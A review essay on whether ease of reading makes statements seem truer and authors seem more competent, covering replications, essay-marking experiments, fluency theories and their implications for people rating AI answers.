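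The first replication took place in classrooms in Britain and the United States. The 246 participants included in the analysis rated concrete statements 3.57 on average and abstract ones 3.54, on a six-point scale. The second took place online with 220 people, and the averages were 3.66 and 3.63. Neither difference was statistically significant (d_z = 0.08 in the first replication and 0.11 in the second).

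Hansen had suggested that statements about Swiss history and culture might seem remote to British and American participants, which could weaken the effect. Henderson and colleagues therefore also wrote replacements about places closer to home, such as changing a statement about the number of bridges in Hamburg to one about the number of surveillance cameras in London. With these replacements the d_z was 0.10 in the classroom and 0.06 online, so remoteness probably does not explain the failure.

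The published confidence intervals are −0.03 to 0.18 for the classroom experiment and −0.01 to 0.22 for the online one. Henderson and colleagues label them as 95% intervals, but they have the width of 90% intervals, which would match the one-sided tests the researchers used. Full 95% intervals would have upper limits of about 0.20 and 0.24, still no more than half the original estimate.

Henderson and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. The classroom results were 3.45 times more likely if there was no benefit than if there was an effect around the original size. Online the ratio was only 1.95, which is weak evidence. Both experiments showed a tiny difference in the predicted direction, so a very small effect remains possible, but a difference of 0.03 of a point would hardly matter to a rater.

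The failed replication has less clear implications for processing fluency. Before the experiments, four students who did not know the hypothesis rated the statements from 1 (most concrete) to 4 (most abstract). The concrete versions averaged 1.67 and the abstract ones 3.27, so the two sets clearly differed in concreteness, but these ratings do not show that one set was easier to read. For example, "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River" is scarcely easier to read than "The Roe River is a tributary of the Missouri River". The replication is good evidence that this kind of concreteness does not make statements seem much truer, but it does not test whether people doubt claims in prose that is hard to read.

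In her doctoral thesis, *Dispelling illusions of truth*, Henderson (2021) argues that the result is also a reason to be sceptical about other claims that subtle changes make statements seem truer. Research on concrete wording does show how far a small experiment can overstate an effect. But the effects of contrast and rhyme both appeared again in later experiments. The main doubt is about their size, since the rhyme effect was much smaller in the Croatian experiment than in the first American one.

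### Grammar and sentence structure

Grammar and sentence structure are central to polish, but none of the experiments above varied either on its own, so they don't show how much a grammatical mistake or a tangled sentence lowers perceived truth. The pairs of concrete and abstract statements come closest, because the two statements in a pair often differ in sentence structure, but all the statements are short and grammatical.

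Schwarz lists the complexity of a message among the things that affect conceptual fluency. If ease has the same effect wherever it comes from, a simple sentence should seem truer than a complicated one with the same meaning. The results of Vogel and colleagues give some reason to expect simple wording to have a larger effect than clear print, since sentence structure affects how easily people grasp the content. But they varied conceptual fluency only by repeating content, so their experiments did not test their prediction about other sources of it.

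A direct test of plain wording would compare sentences such as "Osorno is in Chile" and "Chile is the country in which the city that is called Osorno is". Participants would need to take longer over the second sentence but understand it equally well. Grammatical mistakes are harder to test because they slow readers down and may also make the author seem careless. An experimenter could separate these effects by telling some participants that a computer had introduced the mistakes at random. If those participants still found the ungrammatical statements less true, the author's apparent carelessness would be a less likely explanation.

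### Comparison of the effects

The table includes repeated content for comparison. The experiments used different scales and measures, so the numbers in different rows are only roughly comparable.

| What differs | Effect on perceived truth | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast of print | d = 0.13 in the experiment by Reber and Schwarz; d_z = 0.25 and 0.40 in those by Vogel and colleagues | Several successful replications |
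| Rhyme | About 1.1 points out of nine in the 1999 experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh; 0.24 points out of seven in Croatian | Successful in English and Croatian, but with a much smaller effect in Croatian |
| Concrete wording | d_z = 0.48 in the experiment by Hansen and Wänke; 0.08 and 0.11 in those by Henderson and colleagues | Two large preregistered replications failed |
| Grammar or sentence complexity | No estimate from these experiments | None among these experiments |
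| Repeated content in new words | d_z = 0.54 and 1.03 in the experiments by Vogel and colleagues | Successful; 16 effect sizes in Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis average g = 0.63 |

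## Do readers credit the author of well-presented text with more competence?

Readers tend to think an author is more intelligent when the text uses plain words, and graders give higher marks to essays that are legible and free of mistakes. Many of these effects are about as large as the effect of repetition on perceived truth, and some are larger. It is less clear that ease of reading causes them, because readers may treat a mistake or a messy page as evidence about the author.

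The two explanations make different predictions. If ease of reading is the cause, an awkward typeface should lower readers' opinion of the author even if the author did not choose it. If readers are drawing conclusions about the author, only faults they blame on the author should lower their opinion.

### Needlessly long words

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether the tactic works.

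Oppenheimer took excerpts of 138 to 253 words from six personal statements for graduate study in English. He made a highly complex version by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and a moderately complex version by replacing every third one. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision. He combined the two answers into a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident admission). The original excerpts averaged 0.67, the moderately complex ones −0.17 and the highly complex ones −2.1.

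The students may have objected to misused words rather than long ones, because the longest synonym in a thesaurus is often not quite the right word. Oppenheimer tried to get around this problem in two ways. In the second experiment, 39 students read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes and rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. The half who knew that the author was Descartes gave him an average of 6.5 after reading the simpler translation and 5.6 after the more complex one. Those who did not know gave averages of 4.7 and 4.0. Knowing the author's name therefore changed the ratings about twice as much as the wording did.

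For the third experiment, he chose a sociology abstract full of long words and replaced those of nine letters or more with short synonyms. If careless substitution had caused the first result, the simplified version should have received lower ratings too. Instead, in a sample of 85 students, ratings of the author's intelligence averaged 4.80 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original (d = 0.44).

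The statistical support is weaker than Oppenheimer reports. A p value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the wording had no effect, and the usual cut-off is 0.05. He reports p < 0.05 for the main comparison in all three experiments, but his test statistics correspond to p values of about 0.09 in the first, 0.06 in the second and almost exactly 0.05 in the third. The correlation between complexity and the admission score in the first experiment does have a p value below 0.05. The agreement between the three experiments is more persuasive than any one of them.

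Oppenheimer also asked the students how difficult each passage was. If difficulty explains the effect, the correlation between complexity and the students' ratings of the author should shrink when perceived difficulty is held constant. The correlation fell from −0.24 to −0.14 in the first experiment and from −0.30 to −0.24 in the second, but only from −0.21 to −0.20 in the third. Only the first drop was statistically significant by his test. The students rated difficulty after they had judged the author, so a poor opinion of the author may have made the passage seem harder.

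### Difficult typefaces and faint printing

Oppenheimer's fourth experiment varied how hard a text was to read by changing only its typeface. Fifty-one students read the best of the personal statements in either Times New Roman or a hard-to-read italic decorative typeface. He printed the instructions and rating scales in the same typeface as the statement so that readers would blame the experimenter for it rather than the applicant. Five students he interviewed afterwards did so.

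Readers rated the applicant's intelligence at 4.50 on average in the clear typeface and 4.04 in the difficult one (d = 0.48). This is the paper's best evidence for processing fluency, because the typeface carried no information about the applicant. But the result is significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The two-tailed p value is about 0.10, and the 95% confidence interval for d is roughly −0.1 to 1.0.

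In the fifth experiment, the text was hard to read for an obvious reason. Oppenheimer waited until his department's printer was low on toner and printed some of the questionnaires in faint, streaky text. The 27 students rated the applicant as *more* intelligent when the print was faint (5.0 versus 4.0, d = 1.09) and were more inclined to admit the applicant.

Oppenheimer had predicted this reversal. He argues that people who can see why a text is hard to read try to discount the difficulty and overcorrect. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a difficult text can lower or raise the author's rating depending on how obvious the cause of the difficulty is. Chance could also explain much of an effect of more than one standard deviation in a sample of 27 people.

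Studies using the same method have also found that hard-to-read typefaces make people reason more carefully, a related but different effect. Reber and Greifeneder (2017) note in *Processing Fluency in Education* that this finding seems to replicate only in selected samples or not at all, which is another reason for caution about typefaces.

Oppenheimer did not conclude that long words always count against a writer. An expert may take the absence of jargon to mean that the author is an outsider, and a long word may be the most precise one. He cites research by Pennebaker and King in which students who used more long words in their assignments had higher exam grades. His readers were therefore penalising something that tends to go with better results among real students, though perhaps not when the words come from a thesaurus.

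### Marks for essays

Marking essays is more like rating AI answers than judging an applicant is. The marker reads a whole text, scores it, and is often supposed to judge its content rather than its appearance.

*It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) describes an experiment that James published in 1927. Teachers marked four average compositions by high-school students, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later, the teachers marked the same compositions with the handwriting reversed. A composition scored nine points higher in good handwriting than in poor.

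Graham and colleagues did a meta-analysis of 17 papers on this kind of experiment. In most of them, researchers made two or more versions of the same student essay and had teachers, trainee teachers or college instructors mark them. A negative effect size means the version with the feature in the first column received lower marks.

| Feature of the essay | Average effect on marks | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
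| Poor handwriting, essays by school students | −1.03 | 5 |
| Poor handwriting, essays by college students | −0.39 | 4 |
| Grammatical errors | −0.56 | 5 |
| Spelling errors | −0.38 | 5 |
| Typed instead of handwritten | −0.48 | 7 |

If marks follow a bell curve, the average penalty for grammatical errors would lower an essay from the 50th percentile to about the 29th, and the penalty for spelling errors would lower it to about the 35th.

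In three experiments from the 1960s, markers penalised spelling and grammar errors even though the researchers had asked them to mark the quality of the content. In the largest, which Marshall published in 1967, 150 teachers marked an essay by a student in the last year of school. Misspelling 5% of the words lowered the mark by 0.50 standard deviations, and adding 18 grammatical errors lowered it by 0.49. Of the other two experiments, the one with 66 trainee teachers found penalties of 0.59 standard deviations for spelling and 0.48 for grammar, and the one with 70 found penalties of 0.32 and 1.00.

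These experiments suggest that scoring accuracy separately would not stop polish from influencing raters. But the evidence is limited. Many of the experiments in the meta-analysis used a single essay, so the penalties may partly reflect that essay's subject or quality. The markers in the content experiments had no training in scoring. Graham and colleagues also point out that nobody had tested where the penalty begins, for instance whether misspelling 1% of the words is enough.

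A badly presented essay can get a low mark without the marker judging it by how easy it is to read. Graham and colleagues cite Sheppard's 1929 suggestion that some markers stop reading such an essay before the end, or glance at it and give the grade they think the student deserves.

One pattern in the meta-analysis fits badly with an explanation based on ease of reading alone. If markers penalize errors because they make an essay harder to read, more errors should lower marks further. Yet misspelling 3% of the words lowered an essay's marks by 0.59 standard deviations in one experiment, while misspelling 13% had no effect on an essay's marks in another. This comparison is weak because the second essay was by a college student and had different markers.

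Type is usually easier to read than a student's handwriting, but scorers gave typed copies lower marks in all seven experiments. Graham and colleagues report that scorers in an earlier investigation also preferred handwritten essays, even though they were harder to read. Those scorers gave the writers of handwritten essays the benefit of the doubt, filled in gaps in the text and expected more polish from a typed page.

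Other research contradicts the typing result. *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* reports that raters gave typed transcripts higher scores than the handwritten originals, for content as well as style, and that the difference depended on the quality of the text and its grammatical errors. *Legibility and the rating of second language writing* reviews older experiments on handwriting and typing, and in all but one the neater or typed version scored higher. Perhaps typing raises scores when the handwriting is illegible and lowers them when it makes mistakes more visible.

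Russell and Tao (2004), in *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, tested whether training could remove the difference. Their raters learned about the bias and practised on essays in different formats. According to Graham and colleagues, the trainers also advised them to keep a mental count of the errors they noticed. The penalty for typed essays then almost disappeared (an effect of −0.03), although there were only a handful of raters. Counting errors in both formats would be a sensible remedy if markers had been penalising typed essays because errors stood out more.

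### Handwriting as ease or as evidence

Reber and Greifeneder attribute the effect of handwriting to fluency. In their account, a marker finds neat handwriting easy to read, feels this ease while judging the essay, and mistakes it for a sign of quality. Another explanation could be that markers infer that neat students are diligent.

Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments*, examined whether readers guess the writer's gender from the handwriting and mark accordingly. In two experiments, students at a German university evaluated several essays of varying quality. Each essay appeared in very legible handwriting for some readers and in less legible handwriting for others, and every reader saw both kinds. Legible essays received better evaluations in both experiments, and guesses about gender did not explain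 the difference. Readers may still have inferred other traits from the handwriting, such as diligence or intelligence.

Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013), in *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets*, describe a more direct test from 2010. When the experimenters told readers that legibility affects how easy an essay is to read, legibility no longer influenced the readers' evaluations. The fluency explanation predicts this, because readers who know where the ease comes from should stop crediting it to the essay. However, readers who had been treating neatness as evidence of diligence could also have taken the warning as a hint that handwriting ought not to count.

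Experienced teachers' grading suggests that part of the effect is deliberate. In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation*, Klein and Taub (2005) gave 53 teachers compositions that impartial experts had already graded at 80%. The versions differed in legibility, writing tool, and decoration such as colour or underlining. The teachers let features influence the grade if they considered them fair and relevant, and disregarded those they thought irrelevant. Graham and colleagues put the penalty for poor handwriting in this experiment at 1.10 standard deviations, so the teachers evidently thought legibility relevant.

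Huck and Bounds found in 1972 that markers with neat handwriting penalised messy essays, while markers with messy handwriting did not. The latter group may have found messy writing easier to read, or they may have been unwilling to think badly of people who write as they do.

### Spelling mistakes as evidence about the author

Readers can hold a mistake against its author even when it doesn't make the text harder to read. "Recieve" is as easy to understand as "receive", but it shows that the author did not know the spelling or did not check it. If readers reason this way, the type of mistake should affect how competent they think the author is, even when two types interrupt reading equally.

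*The effect of types of language mistakes* reports an experiment of this kind with 325 people. Each participant read one of six versions of a Facebook post that differed only in their mistakes, then explained the mistakes, described the writer and gave an opinion on the post's subject. Mistakes led to a worse opinion of the writer. Participants blamed typing slips on haste and saw the writer as rash, whereas spelling errors made the writer seem less intelligent. A general feeling of difficulty would not explain this difference. But asking participants to explain the mistakes may have made them think more about the writer than an ordinary reader would.

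Research on online consumer reviews also found that readers react differently to different mistakes, but the pattern was not the same. Readers who generally trust other people saw typing slips as a sign of carelessness and found the reviewer less credible. They attributed misspellings to gaps in knowledge and were willing to overlook them. Readers with little trust in others did not react to either kind of mistake. The same mistake can therefore harm one author more than another, depending on what readers expect of that author.

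In a randomised experiment with online health information, Witchel et al. (2022) found that spelling mistakes lowered laypeople's trust in a paragraph by 9%. Putting a few words in capitals, as if shouting, lowered it by 6%, and doing both lowered it by 14%. A few capitalised words hardly make a paragraph harder to read, so the 6% drop probably reflects readers' impression of the writer. Witchel et al. note that people often judge professionalism, expertise, civility or intelligence by such features.

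These penalties may not transfer directly to AI text, where spelling mistakes are rare. Readers who know that a model wrote the text also cannot attribute a mistake to hurried typing. Raters could still judge a model's competence by other features, such as orderly structure or technical vocabulary. They might then think better of the answer even if those features made it slower to read.

### Smooth and hesitant lecturers

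A lecturer can present the same facts smoothly or haltingly without making mistakes. Researchers call smooth delivery "instructor fluency", although it is a property of the lecture, not of the listener's experience.

In the first experiments on this question, students watched a short video of a lecturer who spoke either smoothly or hesitantly. Those who saw the smooth version believed they had learned more and rated the lecturer as better prepared and more effective, but their test scores were no higher. In a second experiment, students could study the script afterwards. Delivery made no significant difference to how long they spent on it or how much they learned, but the smooth lecturer again received better ratings.

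A short video might exaggerate the effect, because students have little else to go on. *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) therefore used a 22-minute lecture, which is closer to a real class. The same instructor was strong, confident and deliberate in one version, and uncertain, hesitant and disengaged in the other. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues) also found that a smooth delivery made students surer of what they had learned but didn't help them learn more.

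These experiments are relevant to raters because they compare an impression with an objective result. A rater who scores an answer for helpfulness right after reading it may likewise be reporting how well they feel they understood it, which could be more than they actually did. Only a later test, or a task that uses the answer, would show whether the two differ.

The lecture results are weaker evidence about processing fluency. The two versions of the lecturer differed in confidence and engagement as well as in how easy they were to follow, and students may sensibly assume that a confident lecturer has prepared more thoroughly. To isolate ease, researchers could keep the performance the same and add background noise that students would not blame on the lecturer. The noise would have to be mild enough for students to hear every word and unobtrusive enough that they did not make allowances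 for it. Oppenheimer's readers apparently made such allowances for the faint printing.

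## Why would people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth?

Psychologists have several explanations for why statements seem truer when they are easier to process. People may interpret the feeling of ease through their everyday beliefs about what causes it, or they may have learned from experience that easy statements are usually true. Repetition may also work partly by linking ideas in memory, which good prose alone would not do. Relying on ease can be sensible, but only where true statements are easier to process than false ones. If an AI model writes true and false statements equally smoothly, a reader cannot use ease to tell which are true.

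### Feelings as information

Feelings-as-information theory was first developed to explain how mood affects judgement. According to Schwarz, people use their feelings as evidence, like any other information. Someone in a bad mood may judge unrelated things more harshly, but stops once they blame the rain for their mood.

Ease is one of these feelings. On its own, it indicates only that a mental task is going smoothly. People interpret it based on the question they are trying to answer and their lay beliefs, or everyday assumptions about how the mind works. For example, people correctly assume that a word is easier to read if they have seen it recently or if the display is clear. When asked whether they saw a word earlier, they tend to mistake a clearly displayed new word for an old one. When asked how clear the display was, they tend to overestimate the clarity of words they saw earlier.

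Schwarz argues that people judge a claim by whether it fits what they know, is coherent, has supporting evidence, comes from a credible source and is believed by others. Checking these things takes effort, so people often go by how easy the claim is to process. In an experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2007, people watched a recorded group discussion and estimated how many others shared an opinion. The average estimate was 57% if they had heard the opinion once, 67% if one speaker had expressed it three times and 72% if three speakers had each expressed it.

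The theory predicts that people with different beliefs about what ease means will draw different conclusions from it. Winkielman and Schwarz tested this in 2001 by asking people to recall either four childhood events, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. They told some participants that happy memories fade quickly, which implies that memories that come easily are mostly unhappy. Unkelbach and Greifeneder report in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making* that these participants rated their childhood as less happy after the easy task than after the hard one. Participants told that unhappy memories fade showed the opposite pattern.

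Beliefs can also reverse judgements of truth. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes research by Skurnik and colleagues in which people took familiarity as a sign of truth if they believed that most familiar statements were true, and as a sign of falsehood if they believed that most were false.

The theory also predicts that people will disregard ease if they notice an irrelevant cause for it. In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, people recalled examples of their own assertive or unassertive behaviour, and the ease of recall affected how assertive they thought they were. The effect vanished when the experimenters said that background music caused the ease or difficulty. This is consistent with the finding that a warning about legibility removed its influence on essay evaluations.

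A rater who knows that language models write smoothly whether or not they are right could discount ease of reading in the same way. But the rater would have to remember this while reading and work out how much of an answer's plausibility came from its prose. The theory is also hard to refute, because people hold many lay beliefs and researchers can usually find one that fits a result. The best evidence for it therefore comes from experiments that give participants the belief in advance.

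### A learned link between ease and truth

In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) proposed that people associate ease with truth because they have learned that the two go together. Unkelbach and Greifeneder compare this to judging distance. The eyes do not sense distance directly, so people learn to use cues, such as near objects hiding distant ones. Readers cannot see whether an unfamiliar statement is true either, so they may use ease as a cue. Cue validity is how well a cue tracks truth in a given environment.

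If people learn from feedback to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, different feedback should reverse the effect. In the training phase of one of Unkelbach's experiments, people judged statements with well-known answers, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold", and found out each time whether they were right. One group saw all the true statements in high-contrast colours and all the false ones in low-contrast colours, while another group saw the reverse. Both groups then judged obscure statements without feedback. The first group called more of the easy-to-read statements true, as people normally do, but the second group called more of the hard-to-read ones true.

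The second group may simply have learned a rule about colour, such as "pale means true", without using their sense of ease. Unkelbach therefore ran another experiment in which people read a list of statements before similar training with colours. In the final test, all the statements were black on white, and half came from the earlier list. People who had learned to associate faint print with truth called more of the *new* statements true. Their training had used contrast, not repetition, so they seemed to have learned something about ease in general.

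People can also learn whether to rely on ease at all. In *When Fluency Signals Truth*, Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014) used obscure statements because Unkelbach's training statements were so easy that participants could answer from knowledge. In the first of their five experiments, 88 students judged 56 statements in clear or faint colours. All the statements were true, but the researchers tailored the feedback so that clear print appeared to predict truth perfectly for one group and to be unrelated to it for the other. Across the experiments, people relied on ease more when it had previously led to apparently correct answers than when it had misled them.

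This account suggests that raters would stop trusting smooth prose if feedback showed them it was unreliable. But raters who seldom find out which smooth answers were false would have little reason to change.

Learning and lay beliefs can both affect how people interpret ease of reading. Unkelbach and Greifeneder give the example of a crime novel in which all the clues point to one suspect. A new reader who has heard that the obvious suspect is never guilty still feels suspicious of that character, but corrects for it. An experienced reader no longer feels the suspicion. If raters are similar, a warning about smooth prose would help them correct for its effect, while feedback on their own mistakes might change how convincing the prose seems in the first place.

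### Differences between repetition and print

Unkelbach's results suggested that people respond in the same way whether a statement is easy to read because of clear print or because of repetition. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) doubted this in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*. In their first experiment, with 45 students, they used feedback to teach one group that clear print was a sign of falsehood and another group that repetition was. The percentages below combine their separate figures for true and false statements.

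In the final test, the first group called 46% of the clear statements and 51% of the faint ones true, a small reversal of the usual effect. The second group still called more repeated statements true (62%) than new ones (54%). These students had answered nearly all the training statements correctly, but they did not apply what they had learned to obscure statements.

In the second experiment, all the training was about print, and the final test varied both print and repetition. The table shows how often the 47 students included in the analysis called each kind of statement true.

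| What the training taught | Repeated, clear | Repeated, faint | New, clear | New, faint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear print goes with truth | 63% | 56% | 54% | 49% |
| Clear print goes with falsehood | 70% | 78% | 55% | 60% |

Students who had learned to associate clear print with falsehood called more of the faint statements true, but they did not favour new statements over repeated ones. Repetition had a larger effect on them (more than 16 percentage points) than on the other group (about 8).

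Silva and colleagues suggest that a short training session cannot outweigh a lifetime of evidence that repeated statements tend to be true. Statements in clear print may instead seem truer because people mistake ease of reading for familiarity. Silva and colleagues attribute Unkelbach's contrary result to the design of his final test. It varied only repetition, so participants could not apply their training to print and may have applied it to repetition instead.

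Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the students may instead have called repeated statements true because they remembered reading them. The students recognised 82% of the statements from the first list and wrongly claimed to recognise only 9% of completely new ones. If memory explains the result, the experiment compared ease with memory rather than two kinds of ease. Each group also had only 20 to 26 students.

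These experiments didn't test grammar or style, so smooth prose might affect raters the way clear print does or the way repetition does. If it works like clear print, a short period of feedback might be enough to change how raters respond to it. That response could be much harder to change if people have a lifetime of evidence that good writing goes with accuracy.

### Pleasant feelings

A simpler explanation is that ease feels pleasant, and people answer "true" because it is the more positive response. The reversal experiments are evidence against this, since a pleasant feeling would not lead people to call easy statements false.

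Other experiments tested the idea more directly. *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect* (Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues, 2011) found that people rated statements as truer when the statements gave them more positive feelings, but this positivity did not influence the effect of repetition. *Repetition increases both the perceived truth and fakeness of information* (Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, 2020) found in preregistered experiments that people thought repeated statements were more likely to be used as fake news on social media. A pleasant feeling should have had the opposite effect. People may instead have learned that fake news is often repeated. When the question did not specify a context, repetition made statements seem less false, as usual.

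### Coherent links in memory

In *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, Unkelbach and Rom (2017) propose that a statement seems true if its parts have many coherently linked references in memory. These references are the things the reader already associates with those parts. The theory explains the effect of repetition without relying on a feeling of ease.

Most readers of the statement "Verdi's opera *Alzira* is set in Peru" have heard of Verdi and Peru but have never connected them. Reading the statement connects them in memory, so when readers see it again, the ideas already fit together and the statement seems true. "Verdi's *Alzira* is an opera about Peru" should also seem truer, because it has the same references. "Verdi's *Alzira* is set in Mexico" shares some of them but conflicts with the link to Peru.

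Unkelbach and Rom report that the number and coherence of references affected how true repeated statements seemed. New statements also seemed truer if they shared references with earlier ones. *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) extends this to conclusions people could draw from what they had read. For example, someone who has read that one lake is deeper than a second, and that the second is deeper than a third, may find it more believable that the first is deeper than the third.

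The theory fits the finding that repetition makes a claim more believable even when the wording changes. It also fits an older experiment, described by Schwarz, in which encountering the topic "a hen's body temperature" alone made people more likely to believe a later claim that the temperature is about 104°F. But these results do not rule out processing fluency as the explanation, because a statement that matches linked ideas in memory is probably also easier to grasp.

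Referential theory has more difficulty explaining why statements seem slightly truer in dark blue letters than in pale blue ones, because darker print adds no links in memory. Perhaps repetition both strengthens these links and makes statements easier to process, while clear print only makes them easier to process. If so, the average effect of repetition overstates the effect of ease alone.

For AI answers, the theory predicts that false claims will be convincing when they fit ideas the rater already has. Most people know that moving closer to a fire makes them warmer, so the false claim that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun fits what they know and should have some appeal even in clumsy prose. Polish would help mainly if it made the connections between ideas clearer.

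### Faster evidence or a bias towards "true"

Repetition might change how people evaluate a statement, or it might make them more inclined to answer "true" before they have evaluated it. Psychologists try to separate these possibilities with a diffusion model, which uses both people's answers and how long they take to respond.

The model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at a point z and moves up or down until it reaches either 0, where the person answers "false", or an upper boundary a, where the person answers "true". The drift rate v is the average speed at which it moves towards "true". The model also includes a nondecision time for reading the statement and pressing the key. If the noise has a standard size of 1, the chance of answering "true" is

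P("true") = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

or simply z / a if the drift rate is zero.

In an invented example, the upper boundary is 2 and a new statement has a starting point of 1 and no drift, so people call it true 50% of the time. Raising the starting point to 1.2 increases this to 60%, as does raising the drift rate to 0.2 instead. Response times can distinguish the two cases. With the higher starting point, people answer "true" faster on average than "false", because the total starts closer to the upper boundary. In this simple version of the model, a higher drift rate alone leaves the two answers equally fast.

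Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, applied an evidence-accumulation model to judgements by 75 people, who saw repeated and new statements after ten minutes or a week. Repetition increased the drift rate towards "true" (how fast evidence for that answer builds up), biased people towards that answer and shortened nondecision time (the time taken by processes other than the decision itself, such as reading the statement). All three effects were smaller after a week. Stump and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that both perceptual and conceptual fluency contribute to the truth effect.

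In their second experiment, 81 people read a question and then judged a one-word answer to it, so the researchers could measure reading time separately. People read repeated questions faster. When the model included only the time spent on the answer, repetition no longer affected the drift rate, but the bias towards "true" remained. The effect on drift returned when the model also included reading time, possibly because people begin to gather evidence while they read the question.

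Repetition therefore seems to affect both how people gather evidence and how ready they are to say "true", but the estimated relative size of the two effects depends on which part of the response time the model covers. If people are readier to say "true" because they recognise a repeated statement, a polished answer they have never seen would not have that effect. Good prose could still help raters gather evidence faster if it made the answer easier to grasp.

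### When ease is a good guide to truth

Reber and Unkelbach argue that people can be justified in using ease to judge truth. They draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces enough true beliefs. Reber and Unkelbach count a process as reliable if it does better than chance. Relying on repetition can meet that standard if most of the statements people encounter are true.

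Silva and colleagues give two reasons why true statements might be repeated more often than false ones. People usually try to say what they believe is true, and a fact has only one true version but many false ones. For example, people who know what year an opera premiered will all give the same year, while those who guess will give different ones. The right year should therefore come up more often than any single wrong one.

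These reasons apply to repetition and do not show that statements in clear print or graceful prose are more likely to be true. In most experiments on truth and ease of processing, even repetition does not predict truth, because the experimenters repeat true and false statements equally often. Relying on repetition is a mistake in those experiments, but it may serve participants well elsewhere.

Bayes' rule shows how much an easy statement deserves to gain. If T means that a statement is true, F that it is false and E that it reads easily, then

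P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / [P(E given T) × P(T) + P(E given F) × P(F)]

Suppose, in an invented example, that half of all statements are true, and that 70% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones read easily. The chance that an easy statement is true is

0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 64%

A reader who called every easy statement true and every hard one false would be right 65% of the time, which beats guessing.

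Now suppose an AI model makes 95% of its true statements and 95% of its false ones easy to read. Because the two rates are equal, an easy statement is still only 50% likely to be true. A reader who keeps using the old rule will put the chance at 64%, which is 14 percentage points too high.

The same mistake has a smaller effect if the model is usually right. If 90% of its statements are true, a reader who applies the old rule will put the chance that an easy-to-read statement is true at 94%, which is only 4 points too high. The reader has good reason to trust such a model because it is accurate, but ease of reading still gives no evidence that a particular statement is true.

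How well ease of reading predicts accuracy, known as its cue validity, can differ between groups of answers. If weak models both write worse and make more mistakes than strong ones, good prose is some evidence of accuracy when a rater sees answers from both. It may be no evidence when every answer comes from the same strong model. A rater who learned the link from a mixed set could apply it to answers where it no longer holds, unless the rater has already come to distrust polished AI text.

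Ease of reading can even be a sign that an answer is false. The true explanation of the seasons involves the tilt of the Earth's axis, the angle of sunlight and the length of the day, while the false one involves only the Earth's distance from the sun. Suppose that, on some difficult subject, 60% of true answers and 80% of false ones are easy to read. If half of all answers are true, an easy one has only a 43% chance of being true.

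When a rater compares two answers, treating ease of reading as a sign of truth affects the choice only if one answer is easier to read than the other, because otherwise the rater gives both the same undeserved credit.

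## Does it matter whether texts are judged alone or side by side?

It probably matters whether texts are judged alone or side by side. In several experiments, statements that were easier to process seemed truer only if the same people also judged harder ones. A polished answer should therefore gain most when a rater compares it with a clumsy one. The evidence that comparison matters is good when a photograph shown with the claim makes it easier to process, more limited when repetition does, and contradictory when clear print does. Nobody appears to have tested the idea with AI answers.

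### Ease compared with expectation

Relative fluency is how easy a text is to read compared with what the reader expected or has just experienced. A plain sentence stands out in an insurance contract but not in a children's book, although it is equally easy to read in both. Hansen, Wänke and their colleagues argue that people rely mainly on such differences when they judge truth. One reason is that people notice a change more readily than a steady state. Another is that a change is more likely to mean something around them needs reassessing.

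A memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams (1998) suggests that surprise can matter more than ease of processing. People read aloud real words, such as "bottle", and invented ones, and said which they had seen earlier. Some invented words, such as "phrawg", looked strange but sounded like real words. People processed these more slowly than real words, yet more often wrongly believed they had seen them before. If only ease mattered, the real words should have seemed more familiar.

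A comparison might make a text feel easier, or it might leave that feeling unchanged but make people rely on it more. Another experiment by Hansen and Wänke, from 2008, supports the second possibility. Participants first did four tasks that became steadily harder or steadily easier. They then thought of either two arguments about internet voting, which is easy, or eight, which is hard. Those who thought of two found it about equally easy whether or not they had expected it to be, but the ease affected their opinion of internet voting only when it was unexpected. If raters behave the same way, asking them how easy an answer was to read won't show how much they relied on that ease.

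### Clear print and repetition

In most experiments on truth, every participant sees both easy and hard statements. Reber and Schwarz, for example, mixed statements in clear and faint colours. The clear ones may have seemed truer either because they were easy to read or because they were easier to read than the others.

In 2008, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke tried to separate these explanations. They showed people several statements at one level of contrast, followed by a statement at the same or a different level. People rated clear statements truer than faint ones when the contrast changed, but contrast had no effect when it stayed the same.

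This result has not held up well. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that varied how many clear or faint statements appeared in a row. Neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in it affected truth ratings, although people read the clear statements faster and so did find them easier to read.

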